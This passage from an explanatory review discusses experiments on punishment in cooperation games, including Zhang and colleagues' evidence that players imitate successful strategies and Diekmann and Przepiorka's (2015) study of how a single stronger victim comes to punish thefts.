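The fund didn't grow in the way the model describes, though. In the model, pool punishers take over from players who stay out, but in the experiment with the stronger fund, players stayed out in only 0.4 per cent of their decisions. About a third of the players also supported the fund from the beginning. And those who chose it played only with one another, while in the model a pool punisher can be in a group full of defectors or peer punishers. The experiment therefore tests which kind of punishment people prefer once both exist, but not whether the option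 to stay out allows the first punisher to spread.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the assumption that people imitate success. Players saw what each strategy had earned and had 15 seconds to choose a game. When they changed strategy, 71 per cent of the time they moved to one that had earned more. Zhang and colleagues classified 79 per cent of the players as social learners, because at least 90 per cent of each player's decisions fitted a rule of keeping the best strategy or switching to a better one. The short time limit and the display of earnings encouraged this behavior, so people may rely on imitation less elsewhere.

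### When one punisher is enough

In most of the models, every punisher bears the same costs, and defectors face heavier fines when more people punish. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, studied a situation where one punisher is enough. In groups of four, one randomly chosen member could steal half of what each of the others had. If at least one victim paid to reclaim the money, all the victims got back what they had lost. The groups changed after each of the 30 rounds, and in the second half a thief who had to return the money also paid a penalty.

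In some conditions, punishing cost a victim more than she recovered for herself, and in others it cost less. The three victims either all faced the same cost, or one "strong" victim could punish slightly more cheaply:

| Cost to the punisher | Victims | Thefts punished | Punished by exactly one victim | Theft rate with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than she recovers | Equal | 44% | 35% | 63% |
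| More than she recovers | One stronger | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Less than she recovers | Equal | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Less than she recovers | One stronger | 81% | 66% | 21% |

When one victim was stronger, she was far more likely to punish than the others, even if she lost money by doing so. The groups couldn't communicate, but a small difference in costs was enough to settle who should punish. This supports the idea behind coordinated punishment, that people can avoid wasting effort if they know who will act, although the coordination here required neither signals nor a threshold number of punishers.

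When the victims were all equal and punishing cost them more than they recovered, they still punished 44 per cent of thefts. Players who cared only about their own earnings would have punished none. Diekmann and Przepiorka attribute this to a taste for punishing that people brought with them to the laboratory.

The experimenters decided who was strong. Unlike a lone peer punisher in the standard game, a punisher here also recovered her own stolen money. Unequal strength may therefore help explain how a group comes to rely on one enforcer, and perhaps later on a central authority, but only where the enforcer gets some return from punishing or is willing to punish at a loss.
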